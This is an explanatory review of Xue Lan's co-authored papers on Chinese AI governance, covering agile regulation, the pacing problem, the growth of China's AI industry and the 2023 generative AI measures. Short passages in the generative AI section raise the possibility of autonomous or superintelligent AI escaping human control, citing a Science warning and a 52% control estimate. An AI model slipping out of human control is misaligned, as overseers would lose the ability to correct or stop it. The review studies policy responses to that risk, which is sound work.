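# Xue Lan's co-authored papers on AI governance

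## Who wrote these papers, and what problem do they address?

Xue Lan (薛澜) is a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing who studies how governments promote and control new technologies. Since 2019, he and various Chinese colleagues have published journal papers on regulating emerging industries, especially artificial intelligence. Some cover how China's AI industry grew, and others cover how the Chinese state should regulate it or what international arrangements the technology needs. Most were published in Chinese, in public administration and policy journals, and a few in English.

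From 2000 to 2018 Xue was associate dean, executive associate dean and then dean of Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management, according to the biographical note that introduces *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), a translated speech. He is now dean of Schwarzman College, which runs a master's programme for mostly foreign students, and heads the university's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). He also chairs China's National Expert Committee on AI Governance and sits on the United Nations Committee of Experts on Public Administration. He is an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

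Tsinghua founded I-AIIG in 2020. Its staff make recommendations on Chinese AI rules, follow what other governments are doing and organise international conferences. In February 2025 the institute co-hosted the Paris launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research bodies that presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Tsinghua reports that I-AIIG also co-hosted an official side event at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, and that a session in New York followed in September, during the General Assembly.

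### The co-authors

Liang Zheng works at I-AIIG and often represents it in public. He, Yu and Xue wrote the group's 2022 *Regional Studies* paper on the rise of China's AI industry. In *Good Governance of Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Emerging Technologies* (2024), Liang calls China a large AI country that is still some way from being a strong one, with gaps in core theory, basic infrastructure, and key hardware and software. He wants governance that leaves room to close those gaps. In a 2025 commentary for China Daily, he warned that existing governance structures can no longer keep up with the technology.

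Zhao Jing belongs to Tsinghua's Center for Industrial Development and Environmental Governance, which studies new industries and how regulation lags behind them. In 2019, Xue and Zhao published a paper on "agile governance", meaning regulation by early, limited and revisable steps, for emerging industries in general. They turned to the international side of AI in *International Governance of AI* (2024). Jia Kai, of the School of International and Public Affairs at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, joined them for *Agile Governance Practices in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which applies the agile approach to AI.

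Jiang Lidan, an associate professor at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, studies industrial innovation ecosystems and the governance of emerging technologies. She was first author of a 2022 paper with Xue on the governance of "new-generation" AI in China. Xue was first author of their 2025 paper, *Generative AI-driven paradigm shift for future industrial innovation*, which is as much about industrial policy as about regulation. Two other colleagues each co-wrote one paper with Xue, who was first author of both. Pang Zhenjing co-wrote *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence* (2022), and Wang Jingyu, also at Tsinghua, co-wrote *Cutting-edge Trends in AI Development, Governance Challenges, and Response Strategies* (2024).

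### The basic terms

AI governance here covers every way people steer AI, including laws, technical standards, ethical codes, company practices and agreements between states. Xue's 2026 speech develops a long comparison with the car, which was also governed by more than traffic law. For a decade or two after Karl Benz built his prototype, cars were a novelty for the rich and ran on roads made for horse-drawn carriages. Xue dates the supporting arrangements to roughly 1910 to 1945, when governments built highways and introduced driving licences, traffic lights and traffic laws, and businesses supplied petrol stations, credit and insurance.

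The pacing problem is the gap between how fast a technology changes and how fast its rules can follow. For example, cars were on the road for years before driving licences existed.

Soft law means principles, guidelines and standards that are not legally binding. Brookings's *Network architecture for global AI policy* lists voluntary codes of conduct from the G7 and from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, as soft law. It also lists a binding convention that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024. China has both soft law and binding rules. In 2021 a committee chaired by Xue, which advised the Ministry of Science and Technology, published ethical norms for AI. In 2023 the government issued a regulation that requires providers of generative AI to carry out security assessments.

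Xue also used the story of the car to argue that technology and society shape each other, rather than technology moving first and society then adapting. Cheap cars created a demand for roads, and better roads in turn created a demand for cars. He made a similar point about the European Union's data protection regulation, which limits the data that developers can use. On this view, rules influence what a technology becomes as well as catching up with it. This is a little hard to reconcile with the papers' heavy reliance on the pacing problem, which treats technology and rules as developing separately, each at its own pace.

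### The main papers

The table lists the papers in order of publication. The English titles are those that the journals or the authors themselves use.

| Authors, in order | Title | Journal, year and pages | Kind of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and Zhao | Toward agile governance: The pattern of emerging industry development and regulation | 中国行政管理 (*Chinese Public Administration*), 2019, no. 8, 28–34 | Conceptual |
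| Yu, Liang and Xue | A data-driven global innovation system approach and the rise of China's artificial intelligence industry (in English) | *Regional Studies*, 2022 | Case study |
| Jiang and Xue | The current challenges and paradigm transformation of new-generation AI governance in China (我国新一代人工智能治理的时代挑战与范式变革) | 公共管理学报 (*Journal of Public Management*), 2022, 19(2), 1–11 | Conceptual |
| Xue and Pang | Ethical governance of artificial intelligence: An integrated analytical framework (in English) | *Journal of Digital Economy*, 2022, 1(1), 44–52 | Conceptual |
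| Xue, Jia and Zhao | Agile Governance Practices in Artificial Intelligence: Categorizing Regulatory Approaches and Constructing a Policy Toolbox (人工智能敏捷治理实践：分类监管思路与政策工具箱构建) | 中国行政管理 (*Chinese Public Administration*), 2024, 40(3) | Comparative |
| Xue and Zhao | International Governance of AI: Analysis Based on Technical Characteristics and Issue Attributes (人工智能国际治理：基于技术特性与议题属性的分析) | 国际经济评论 (*International Economic Review*), 2024, no. 3, 52–69 | Conceptual |
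| Xue and Wang | Cutting-edge Trends in AI Development, Governance Challenges, and Response Strategies (人工智能发展的前沿趋势、治理挑战与应对策略) | 行政管理改革 (*Administrative Reform*), 2024, no. 8, 4–13 | Conceptual |
| Xue, Laura Zanotti, Gu Jiawei and others | Global governance of artificial intelligence: Challenges and pathways (人工智能的全球治理：挑战与进路) | 探索与争鸣 (*Exploration and Free Views*), 2025, no. 1, 108–121 | Opinion (symposium) |
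| Xue and Jiang | Generative AI-driven paradigm shift for future industrial innovation (生成式人工智能驱动未来产业创新的范式变革) | 中国科学院院刊 (*Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*), 2025, 40(5), 820–827 | Conceptual |

Conceptual work dominates the list. Readers should expect classifications, frameworks and recommendations more often than measurement.

### Five obstacles to governing AI

The most compact statement of the problem comes from Xue and Wang, who published in a journal of China's national school of administration. They start from large models, which have brought economic and social gains and also new dangers. Some of the dangers arise inside the technology, some from the way people apply it, and some from its effects on the economy and society. According to Xue and Wang, the harm can fall on individuals, on states or on humanity as a whole. Five difficulties then stand in the way of dealing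 with it:

- Technology and governance develop at different speeds.
- Regulators and the firms they regulate lack information about each other.
- The costs and benefits of preventing risk are out of balance.
- The international bodies concerned with AI do not coordinate.
- The geopolitical environment is unstable.

Xue had explained most of this list a few months earlier, at a forum in Beijing in March 2024. According to *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024), the China Development Research Foundation's summary of the session on AI development and governance, he said that rules fall behind the technology because each new law or regulation has to go through rounds of argument and consultation while the technology keeps developing.

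China's own record suggests that how quickly a government regulates also depends on what it is worried about. China issued its regulation on generative AI in July 2023, about eight months after the release of ChatGPT. Singer and colleagues point out that the security assessments it requires are chiefly meant to prevent politically sensitive content. They found no comparable rules on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models as of June 2025, although Chinese experts had been discussing such risks since the late 2010s. The pacing problem is therefore partly a matter of priorities, and quicker procedures alone would not remove it.

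The most distinctive part of the list is Xue's account of the information problem. He said that companies do not know which risks the government cares about most, and officials do not know what risks the technology may bring. Sometimes, he said, the two share a "common ignorance". In the usual textbook case, only one side lacks information, as when a factory knows what it discharges into the river and the inspector has to find out. A regulator can order a company to disclose what it is hiding, but if neither side knows the risks, they have to find out together, which is one reason the group favours continuous contact between regulators and industry. Xue based the claim on field research, though the China Development Research Foundation does not record how many firms or officials he and his colleagues spoke to.

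The point about costs is less clear. Xue said that misusing AI is cheap and guarding against misuse is expensive. According to the summary, he added that prevention costs far more than the harm the technology might do. Taken literally, that would be an argument for leaving AI alone, which is plainly not his position. He more likely meant that defence costs more than attack. A fraudster can fake a voice for almost nothing, while banks, telephone companies and the police all have to pay to detect the fake. Xue and Wang's phrase, an imbalance of costs and benefits, would fit either reading. The difference matters for policy because the first reading would support less regulation, while the second would support having someone pay for more protection.

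The last two obstacles are international. The first is what political scientists call a "regime complex", a set of overlapping international bodies and rules on one subject with no single authority above them. Xue regards AI as a typical case. No country, international organisation or company can handle the problem alone, yet many have a stake in it, some capacity to act and a wish to take part. The second obstacle is geopolitical rivalry, which makes the first worse because overlapping bodies can divide up the work only if the major powers want them to.

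Xue and Wang propose addressing these difficulties through more investment in safety, a better regulatory system, self-regulation by companies and closer international cooperation. The Chinese abstract lists improving the regulatory system as the second proposal, but the English abstract has "adopting agile governance practices", the group's preferred method, in its place.

At least one later survey, Sun and Yusufu's *Global Legislative Developments in AI Governance* (2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, cites the paper for a general remark about how machine learning identifies patterns. This shows that other scholars know the paper, but not that they have tested or adopted the list of obstacles.

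### An author who also advises the government

Few people are as well placed as Xue to describe what Chinese regulators and companies do not know about each other. He advises the State Council, and he chaired the ministry committee that wrote ethical norms for AI developers. An outside scholar could have guessed that this "common ignorance" existed but would have struggled to observe it. Xue also hears the foreign side of the argument directly. He signed two of the three statements that Singer and colleagues examined from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. In May 2026 he took part in a discussion of advanced AI that US Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill.

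The same position is a reason to read him with some caution. Singer and colleagues explain that academics are among the main channels through which policy ideas reach the Chinese leadership, and that university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, so that research priorities stay in line with national objectives. Public money also supports much of the work. The National Social Science Fund, a state programme, helped pay for both the 2024 paper on agile AI governance and the one on international governance. Such funding is ordinary in China and does not dictate conclusions, but it gives authors little reason to question the state's goals. Xue and Jiang open their paper by quoting the government's 2025 work report, and they present generative AI as a source of first-mover advantage in the rivalry between great powers. They take the state's goals as given and ask how to achieve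 them.

The papers' omissions therefore deserve as much attention as their contents. None of Xue and Wang's five obstacles concerns the state's own use of AI or its control of what models may say, even though political content is the main concern of the security assessments in China's generative AI regulation. When a paper and a later policy agree, the paper may have influenced the policy, but an adviser may equally have been describing a policy that officials were already preparing. When the authors judge how well China's approach is working, one of them is assessing a system he helped design.

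Xue's views are not simply the government's, however. In 2024 he co-authored an article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents, Singer and colleagues found that the leadership's immediate priority was innovation and economic growth. They count Xue among a small group of "policy entrepreneurs" who have tried to move catastrophic risk up the official agenda, with some success abroad but little binding regulation at home by mid-2025.

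## Why did China's AI industry grow, and what does generative AI change?

China's leaders have put growth first, and the country's AI industry has grown a good deal. The core industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 and had over 6,200 companies, according to official figures in Long and Fang's *Future Industries* (2026). In *A data-driven global innovation system approach* (2022), Yu, Liang and Xue argued that the industry's earlier growth came from resources that formed in several parts of the world, which Chinese companies brought together at home under loose rules.

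### How scattered resources became an industry

The concept of a global innovation system describes where an industry gets what it needs. Binz and Truffer (2017) proposed it in *Global Innovation Systems* because earlier researchers usually studied innovation within a chosen country or region. Binz and Truffer start instead from four resources that a new technology needs: knowledge, a market, financial investment and legitimacy, meaning acceptance by users and authorities. Each resource forms in its own subsystem, a network of people and organisations working under shared rules. The researcher has to find out whether that network fits inside one country.

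Something then has to connect the subsystems, which Binz and Truffer call "structural coupling". A multinational company, a research programme or a regular conference can do this. Binz and Truffer give the hypothetical example of a cure for AIDS that needs money from a global foundation, science from specialised institutes in one country, vaccine technology from a regional cluster and first users in university hospitals around the world.

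In the Chinese abstract of their paper, Yu and colleagues class AI as a typical "market-anchored" system, which in Binz and Truffer's scheme combines mobile knowledge with local markets. Knowledge is mobile when people can write it down and send it anywhere, as with the results of formal science. Craft knowledge is less mobile because it tends to stay where people work side by side. Markets are local when products need adapting to local users and rules, unlike solar panels, which sell in much the same way everywhere.

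Yu and colleagues add data to the four resources and call it a "foundation-level" resource. Binz and Truffer had illustrated their framework with wind power, solar power, carbon capture and electric cars, which don't depend on data as machine learning does. A speech recogniser, for instance, doesn't work until someone has trained it on recordings. According to the summary in *‘Buzz-and-Pipeline’ Dynamics in AI Innovation Network* (2025), a study of a Shanghai technology district, Yu and colleagues found that knowledge and finance for AI have loose links across the world, while markets, legitimacy and data are "sticky", meaning that they tend to stay in one place. For example, an engineer in Beijing can read an American paper on the day it appears, but records of what Chinese shoppers buy accumulate at the companies that serve them.

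Markets, legitimacy and data form locally, where national rules have the most influence, and Yu and colleagues find that China's loose institutions helped all three to form. Entrepreneurs and digital platforms connected China to knowledge and capital available abroad. The companies that controlled data then gained influence over new rules, so the industry came to shape some of the institutions that had let it grow.

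### Alibaba as a worked example

The history of Alibaba, the e-commerce company, shows how these factors worked together. The facts come from Lundvall and Rikap's *China's catching-up in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which uses them for a somewhat different argument.

Much of the investment was foreign. SoftBank, Fidelity and two other investors put a further 82 million US dollars into Alibaba when it was competing with eBay for the Chinese market. The state helped Alibaba win this domestic market. Tight banking rules delayed the Chinese launch of eBay's payment service, PayPal, which gave Alibaba's service, Alipay, time to grow. Alibaba also gained data from its customers in this market. In 2019 Alipay had about 500 million users, compared with 22 million for Apple Pay in the United States, and payment records made it possible to offer cheap financial services to small traders with no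 credit history.

Alibaba had to work harder for legitimacy. In 2011 its co-founder Jack Ma split off Alipay as a mainly Chinese-owned company to secure official approval, which annoyed Yahoo and SoftBank, then Alibaba's main shareholders. To gain knowledge, Alibaba worked with Chinese universities and set up research centres abroad. Of its seven new AI research centres, three were in the United States, one in Israel and one in Singapore.

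Alibaba also gained influence over the rules, as Yu and colleagues would expect. Experts from Alibaba and four other technology companies helped public bodies write China's white paper on AI standards. But that influence had limits. The government halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate that runs Alipay, and the central bank wanted Ant to hand its credit data to a state-controlled scoring company.

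The example also suggests that the rules were "loose" only for domestic companies, which they protected from foreign competition. China was lenient with Alibaba but strict with eBay. Lundvall and Rikap regard the Great Firewall, the system of blocks and filters that China introduced in 1997, as a precondition for the rise of the Chinese technology giants, because it limited foreign companies' access to internet business. Meanwhile, officials tolerated the offshore holding companies through which Chinese firms raised foreign capital.

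The original framework also doesn't fully explain the role of foreign capital. Binz and Truffer expected mainly local investors to finance industries with local markets, because outsiders would struggle to pick the winners. But in early 2021 SoftBank held about 25% of Alibaba, and the South African group Naspers held 31% of Tencent, the maker of the WeChat app.

### How strong is the evidence?

Yu and colleagues drew on interviews and studied one country. This method suits tracing a sequence, such as how a platform raised money, gathered data and then influenced a rule. It cannot show that loose institutions caused the industry's growth, because the study did not include a country that had equally loose rules and no AI industry. Two of the three authors later worked with Gherhes and others on a comparison with Canada. *Technological trajectories as an outcome of the structure-agency interplay*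 traces Canada's path in AI to a stable institutional environment that various actors reinforced. Loose institutions may therefore have been one route into AI rather than a general requirement.

The claim about data has better support. In *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (2020), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman argued that the Chinese state helped AI companies by collecting data and giving them access to it. In the 2022 journal version, they examined facial-recognition companies with police contracts and measured how much surveillance video each police agency could collect. Contracts that came with a lot of data led companies to develop substantially more commercial software than contracts that came with little. This supports Yu and colleagues on the importance of data, but the data came from state surveillance rather than a lightly regulated consumer market.

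### Competing provinces and dominant companies

Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, found that 14 provinces had issued 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016, before the State Council published the 2017 plan that many foreign analysts read as the start of a coordinated national drive. After 2017, some of these provinces repackaged old plans as responses to Beijing to get central support. Provinces competed for the same engineers, investors and companies with subsidies, tax benefits and cheap rent, and made bigger promises as they competed. Eleven provincial-level governments set targets for 2020 that added up to a core AI industry of 344 billion yuan, more than twice the national target of 150 billion. In Beijing, four central agencies fought over who should manage AI policy.

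Zeng's evidence of competition is stronger than his evidence about who moved first. One of his early examples, from Guangdong, was a plan for "intelligent manufacturing", which counts as an AI plan only on a broad definition. Zeng complains that "AI" is so vague a term that companies put the label on ordinary products to win subsidies. He also thought that foreign analysts exaggerated China's progress, but later events have weakened that claim. The official figure for 2025 is above the 1 trillion yuan that the 2017 plan set for 2030. Zeng's warnings about inflated statistics still apply, but Long and Fang report that Chinese open-source models also ranked first in worldwide downloads in 2025.

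Zeng's account fits fairly well with that of Yu and colleagues. Both treat private companies as the main drivers of the industry's growth, and Zeng also points to the provincial governments that competed to attract them.

Lundvall and Rikap give more weight to the largest companies. They describe a "corporate innovation system", a network of universities, suppliers and other firms in which one dominant company sets the direction. In their view, China caught up because such networks grew together with the national innovation system, which includes public universities, state research funding and telecommunications. They tested this by examining Alibaba's and Tencent's scientific papers. Both companies collaborated most often with Chinese institutions, but 37% of Alibaba's papers and 30% of Tencent's had a co-author based in the United States. Only 5% of Google's papers had a co-author based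 in China. Joint papers are a rough measure because companies keep much of their research secret, but the pattern is consistent with the claim that platforms like these connected China to foreign knowledge.

Lundvall and Rikap also ask who gains from these ties. Alibaba and Zhejiang University, for example, set up a joint research institute but had not applied for any joint patents by May 2021. Lundvall and Rikap argue that the giants are especially well placed to profit from public spending on education and science.

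The foreign links have since weakened. *‘Buzz-and-Pipeline’ Dynamics* combines patents from 2000 to 2022 with 20 interviews in Zhangjiang, the Shanghai district. As multinationals withdrew and Western governments restricted technology, universities became the main source of AI innovation there, and government support became crucial. Yu and colleagues' account of platforms bringing in knowledge and money from abroad may describe a period that is now ending.

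### What Xue and Jiang expect from generative AI

Xue and Jiang write mainly about how generative AI will affect "future industries", the Chinese policy term for fields at an early stage, such as biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G. They argue that these industries need generative AI as a source of new technology, and that AI developers need the industries as a demanding place to test it. A model that does well in the laboratory may fail in a hospital or a self-driving car, and developers can find out only by using it there. The argument suits China's position, because deployment in robotics, autonomous driving and smart manufacturing is the strongest part of the country's AI sector, according to the East Asian Institute's *China's AI takes off* (2026).

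Xue and Jiang then claim that generative AI is changing innovation in three ways. One way is by changing how knowledge is produced. Older systems applied rules written by people, whereas generative models learn unstated connections from large amounts of text, images and sound. For instance, such a model could use clinical knowledge from medical texts to read scans.

Xue and Jiang also expect AI to act more on its own, changing from a tool into something closer to an actor. They say that open-source models running on local machines gather data from use and improve themselves. This is overstated, because a downloaded model normally stays the same until someone retrains it. Their points about oversight are stronger. People often cannot trace a model's data, reproduce its output or explain its decisions, and those who rely on it may lose the habit of judging for themselves. Xue and Jiang also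 cite a study by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimating that humans would have only a 52% chance of controlling a superintelligence, even with ideal oversight. No superintelligence exists to test, so this figure depends heavily on the researchers' assumptions about the gap between the system and its overseers.

The last change is in economic value, which Xue and Jiang write as a product: high-density data × high-precision algorithms × high-level computing power. They argue that better data improves the algorithms, which creates demand for more computing power, which yields more data, so value grows exponentially. That requires each round of the loop to add a steady percentage. If each factor instead grew by a fixed amount a year, the product would grow roughly as a cube, which is much slower in the long run. Xue and Jiang do not estimate the percentage or give units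 for the three factors. They also concede that data may outgrow computing power, which would slow the models' development and waste energy. This is a practical worry for China, as Lundvall and Rikap counted advanced chips among its main weaknesses.

The paper makes a conceptual argument about the three shifts, with examples but no data or tests. The closest thing to a test is *Drivers of innovation in China's AI industry*, a systematic review of 38 empirical studies, which found that adopting AI rarely had an apparent direct effect on innovation. Most of the evidence pointed to an indirect effect, through staff skills and organisational learning. If that holds for generative AI, a company that buys a model without training its staff will see little of the promised change.

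### The proposals

Most of Xue and Jiang's recommendations are industrial policy. They want a programme for technical ideas on which experts disagree, and pilot zones in places such as Xiong'an, the new city near Beijing, with tax cuts and investment funds. They also propose AI courses and competitions for teenagers, and visiting posts for foreign scientists while some Western governments are cutting research budgets.

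Xue and Jiang make their governance proposals under the official formula of "inclusive and prudent" regulation (包容审慎), which means giving new industries room to develop while watching their risks. They want a cross-checked safety evaluation for new generative AI, in which lawyers, company managers, engineers, officials and academics assess each technology together. An industry association or a leading company would run the evaluation with government support. They intend the mix to avoid both the short-sightedness of the market and the slowness of officials. But if a leading company ran it, that company would be judging its competitors' products, and perhaps its own. Xue and Jiang also do not say whether a bad result would stop a release.

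Xue and Jiang's most original idea is a public library of failed experiments. Developers would disclose records such as logs of crashed training runs, and specialists would label them so that others could search them and use them to build public tests. Teams whose failures revealed a common technical obstacle, or showed great promise, would receive subsidies, resources or public recognition. The library could save a lot of duplicated work. But companies that contributed would be showing rivals what they had tried, so the reward would have to be worth more to them than secrecy. They call for strict review of the claims, and Zeng's reports of companies that faked AI work for subsidies suggest that reviewers would have a lot to check.

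For the gravest risks, including loss of control over autonomous AI, Xue and Jiang propose early warnings and a circuit breaker (熔断机制). Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading when prices fall too far, but Xue and Jiang do not say what signal would trigger one for AI, who would act on it, or what they would switch off. Open-source models, which they praise for spreading through industry, would be the hardest to shut down because a developer cannot switch off copies that run on other people's machines.

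## How should China regulate AI that changes faster than its rules?

In 2025, Xue and Jiang proposed safety evaluations and circuit breakers. Xue and his colleagues have worked longer on their general method, agile governance, in which regulators take early, limited steps and revise them as they learn.

### Where the idea came from

In *Agile Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Hua traces the term "agile governance" to *Agile Governance* (2018), a World Economic Forum white paper on how governments should respond to rapid technological change. The Forum defined it as "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policy-making", and added that governments no longer make policy alone. This is too broad for an official to act on. In 2019, Xue and Zhao applied the idea more narrowly, to regulating emerging industries.

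By then the term was already in official use in China. In June 2019, two months before Xue and Zhao's article appeared, the expert committee that Xue chairs issued eight principles for responsible AI. The last of them was agile governance, as Liu Xiaoxiao and Yang Guoliang note in *Structural characteristics and optimization paths of China's artificial intelligence governance policies* (2026). Hua also finds the term in the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and in a safety framework that the national cybersecurity standards committee released in September 2024.

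### What it asks of regulators

Self-driving cars illustrate the time pressure. According to *Agile Governance* (2024), a study by Shen, Zhu and Zhang from a Chinese automotive research centre, a Chinese law usually takes three to five years to pass. Carmakers used to renew a model every 40 to 50 months but now do so every 12 to 15, so a law may be two or more product generations behind when it takes effect. China normally checks cars against mandatory standards before they go on sale. This works when engineers know the dangers, but nobody yet knows everything that a standard for self-driving cars should cover.

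Shen and colleagues recommend "fast process and light force". When the government acts fast, companies learn what it thinks while they can still change course cheaply. Using light measures also limits the damage if the government has guessed wrong.

Xue gave a similar account in a June 2026 interview with Kaiser Kuo for the Sinica Podcast's *Agile Governance*. He said that regulators have to give up trying to be comprehensive and accurate about everything, because AI changes while they are still consulting, and that they also have to stop treating companies as enemies in a game of cat and mouse. Xue considers AI a special case even among new technologies, because advanced models can change within weeks and AI affects almost every part of life, whereas biotechnology affects only certain sectors.

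The request to stop playing cat and mouse is the most debatable part. It follows from Xue's point about "common ignorance", but Shen and colleagues justify cooperation by arguing that companies understand the technology better than officials do. If so, a company may also know about a danger and prefer not to disclose it, and a regulator that relies on the company for information may not find out. Agile governance needs some way, such as independent testing or penalties for concealment, to tell whether a company is unaware of a danger or hiding it.

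Cooperation can also extend to joint reports. Xue's own institute and Alibaba drafted one on global AI governance and China's approach to it, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*. They wrote that China had formed a basic framework for governing generative AI and would keep revising it as the technology developed. Alibaba knows a great deal about the subject, but it also has to obey the rules the report describes.

### Sorting AI into classes

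By 2024 Xue had turned to the more practical question of how to make AI governance agile. In the abstract of their paper on the subject, Xue and colleagues observe that almost everyone now agrees on the need for agility but that officials have little guidance on how to achieve it. Government departments work as hierarchies, which makes them bad at handling uncertainty and resolving tensions between institutions. Reformers have therefore often used classification to break a large, confusing subject into parts that a department can manage.

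The paper compares how AI businesses and technologies develop in different fields and reviews international experience of regulating them. Xue and colleagues use this to derive a set of dimensions for classifying risks, along with a "full-spectrum" toolbox of policies. An official would classify an industry by its characteristics, then choose a combination of tools from the matching part of the toolbox. The abstract describes this procedure but doesn't list the classes or the tools.

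Such a toolbox might include measures already in China's rules. In 2021 nine agencies jointly issued guidance on algorithms, which provided for official filing, inspections, risk monitoring and security assessments. Officials could also use technical standards, ethical principles or warnings. For instance, a regulator might only ask a film recommendation service to file a description of its algorithm, but require a medical system to pass an assessment before any hospital used it.

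General-purpose models make this harder because the same model can write advertisements, answer medical questions and produce computer code, so it doesn't belong to any one industry. One solution is to classify the service rather than the model, which would put a medical chatbot and an advertising tool in different classes even if they ran on the same model. That leaves out dangers that come from the model itself, whatever people use it for. The classes will also go out of date, so officials will have to revise them as well as the rules.

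### Where ethics fits in

In 2022, Jiang and Xue called for a change of paradigm in China's AI governance. In another paper that year, Xue and Pang placed AI in a longer history of technology governance, which they described as moving from scientific rationality to social rationality and then towards higher ethical standards.

Xue and Pang look for ethical problems in four systems, which they call technology, value, innovation and order. They then match four strategies to the stages of a technology's life:

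| Stage | Strategy |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Ethical embedding |
| Design and manufacturing | Ethical assessment |
| Experimental promotion | Ethical adaptation |
| Deployment and application | Ethical construction |

Xue and Pang apply the framework to self-driving cars. Embedding might mean that engineers decide during development how a car should treat pedestrians, and adaptation might mean changing that decision after trials on public roads. Some groups supply facts or expert analysis, some provide tools for regulation, and some express what Xue and Pang call "ethical emotions", which gives public unease a recognised place in the process.

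The framework supports agile governance by involving many participants and starting well before a product reaches the market. Agile governance gives officials a fast, revisable procedure but doesn't tell them what to aim for, and Xue and Pang at least ask which values are at stake. However, their four stages assume that a technology moves in order from research to public use. AI developers often release a model, learn from its users and retrain it, so research and deployment happen at the same time. An ethical check assigned to one stage would then have to be repeated for each new version.

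### The generative AI measures, from draft to final text

China's 2023 rules on generative AI are a good test of the method. Regulators following it would have produced a first version quickly, kept the burden light, changed the text after hearing from companies, and continued to revise it afterwards.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, took the lead. It already had a record of binding rules. In August 2021 it had published a draft set of thirty rules on recommendation algorithms, and the Carnegie Endowment (2022) judged its approach to be the most mature and rule-based in Chinese AI governance, as well as the most concerned with how AI spreads information. It published the draft on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. Seven agencies issued the final "interim measures" in July. Several duties had become lighter:

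| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective steps to improve these qualities |
| Research | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the provider offers no service to the public in China |
| Forbidden output | Providers must retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Providers must correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
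| Fines under the measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases | None, though other laws still apply |

The demand about training data would have been particularly hard to meet. According to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), early Chinese models drew on open-source models such as Meta's Llama, whose training data included Reddit and Wikipedia, and therefore material that China censors. No developer could guarantee that everything in such data was true.

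The speed and the changes are what one would expect from agile governance. The final text also included a commitment to "inclusive and prudent" regulation and to "classified and tiered" regulation (分类分级), which means different rules for different kinds of AI and levels of risk. It left the detailed classes for later, and Xue, Jia and Zhao tried to define them the following year.

But ordinary lobbying could have produced the same changes. Alice Zhu, a Hong Kong lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told The Star that some influential technology companies had successfully pressed for changes to draft policies. She was speaking generally, so it is hard to say how much they influenced this draft. All four changes in the table reduce what companies have to do. Officials may have made them because they learned that the draft was unworkable, which is the kind of learning Xue has in mind, or because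 the companies had the power to resist it. A clearer case of agile governance would include a rule that officials tightened after discovering a new danger.

Despite their light touch, the measures kept security assessments for services that could influence public opinion, so companies had more freedom in research than in what their chatbots could tell the public.

Since 2023 the government has added to the measures. In 2025 it issued labelling rules for AI-generated content, which built on requirements from 2022. China Daily's *Progressive AI regulation* (2026) presents this as gradual regulation and takes the word "interim" as a sign that a fuller AI law may follow. The approach does look gradual, though it is easier for the government to add a rule than to admit that an earlier one was wrong.

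### How much of China's regulation is agile?

Liu and Yang offer the broadest evidence on this question. They searched the websites of central Party and government bodies for policies issued between January 2017 and April 2024, using keywords such as "artificial intelligence", "data", "network" and "algorithm". They selected 42 closely related documents, 35 of them from 2021 to 2023. They coded each one by hand, in two rounds, for its subject, the groups it addressed and the type of policy tool. A document could fall into several categories but counted only once in each.

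Of the 42 documents, 22 (52.38%) were binding laws and regulations, nine were plans, six were sets of standards and five were statements of principle. Liu and Yang conclude that hard law dominates and that soft constraints are too weak. They warn that the cost of compliance may crowd out innovation. They also say companies play a fairly weak part in making policy, which contradicts the picture of regulators and companies as partners. However, they did not measure companies' involvement.

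These figures do not disprove the claim that China governs agilely, because a binding rule can still be quick, limited and easy to revise, as the generative AI measures were meant to be. Counting documents also gives a long national law the same weight as a short departmental rule. To test agility directly, a researcher would need to record how long each rule took to write, how often officials revised it and how strictly they enforced it.

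The headline figure also depends on which documents were chosen. Data protection accounted for 35 of the 64 subject codes, compared with 12 for general AI governance and two for computing power. Laws and regulations made up 57.14% of the codes for data protection and 60% of those for algorithms, but soft law dominated general AI governance. China's hard law is therefore concentrated in data and algorithms, while its approach to AI as a whole relies more on plans, standards and principles. This is closer to treating different problems differently than one would conclude from the headline figure.

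Liu and Yang's count of the groups that policies addressed is more troubling. Of 115 codes, 37 concerned managers, a category that includes government bodies. Developers and suppliers had 34 each, and users had only ten. Liu and Yang point out that people harmed by an algorithm still have few ways to seek redress. Xue's account of agile governance centres on the regulator and the company, so closer cooperation between them would not by itself correct this.

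Their remedy is fairly close to Xue's. They want firm law for high-risk uses such as biometric identification and public surveillance, and more soft law in fast-moving fields such as generative AI. They also propose user committees and a right to object to automated decisions.

### Could companies and users do more of the work?

Jiang Xiaojuan, an economist at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, doubts that governments can keep up even if they improve their methods. In *分布式AI治理* (2025), she argues that regulators understand particular uses of AI less well than the people involved in them, and that companies have stronger incentives to develop AI than officials have to govern it. Like Xue, she also points to the pacing problem.

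Jiang proposes "distributed governance", in which companies, users and technical groups form many voluntary communities. Each community would have its own rules and technical tools to check that members follow them. Companies would join because they care about their reputations, face competition and need to satisfy foreign regulators. She compares central regulation to a cathedral, which a few people design, and distributed governance to a bazaar, where many people make their own arrangements.

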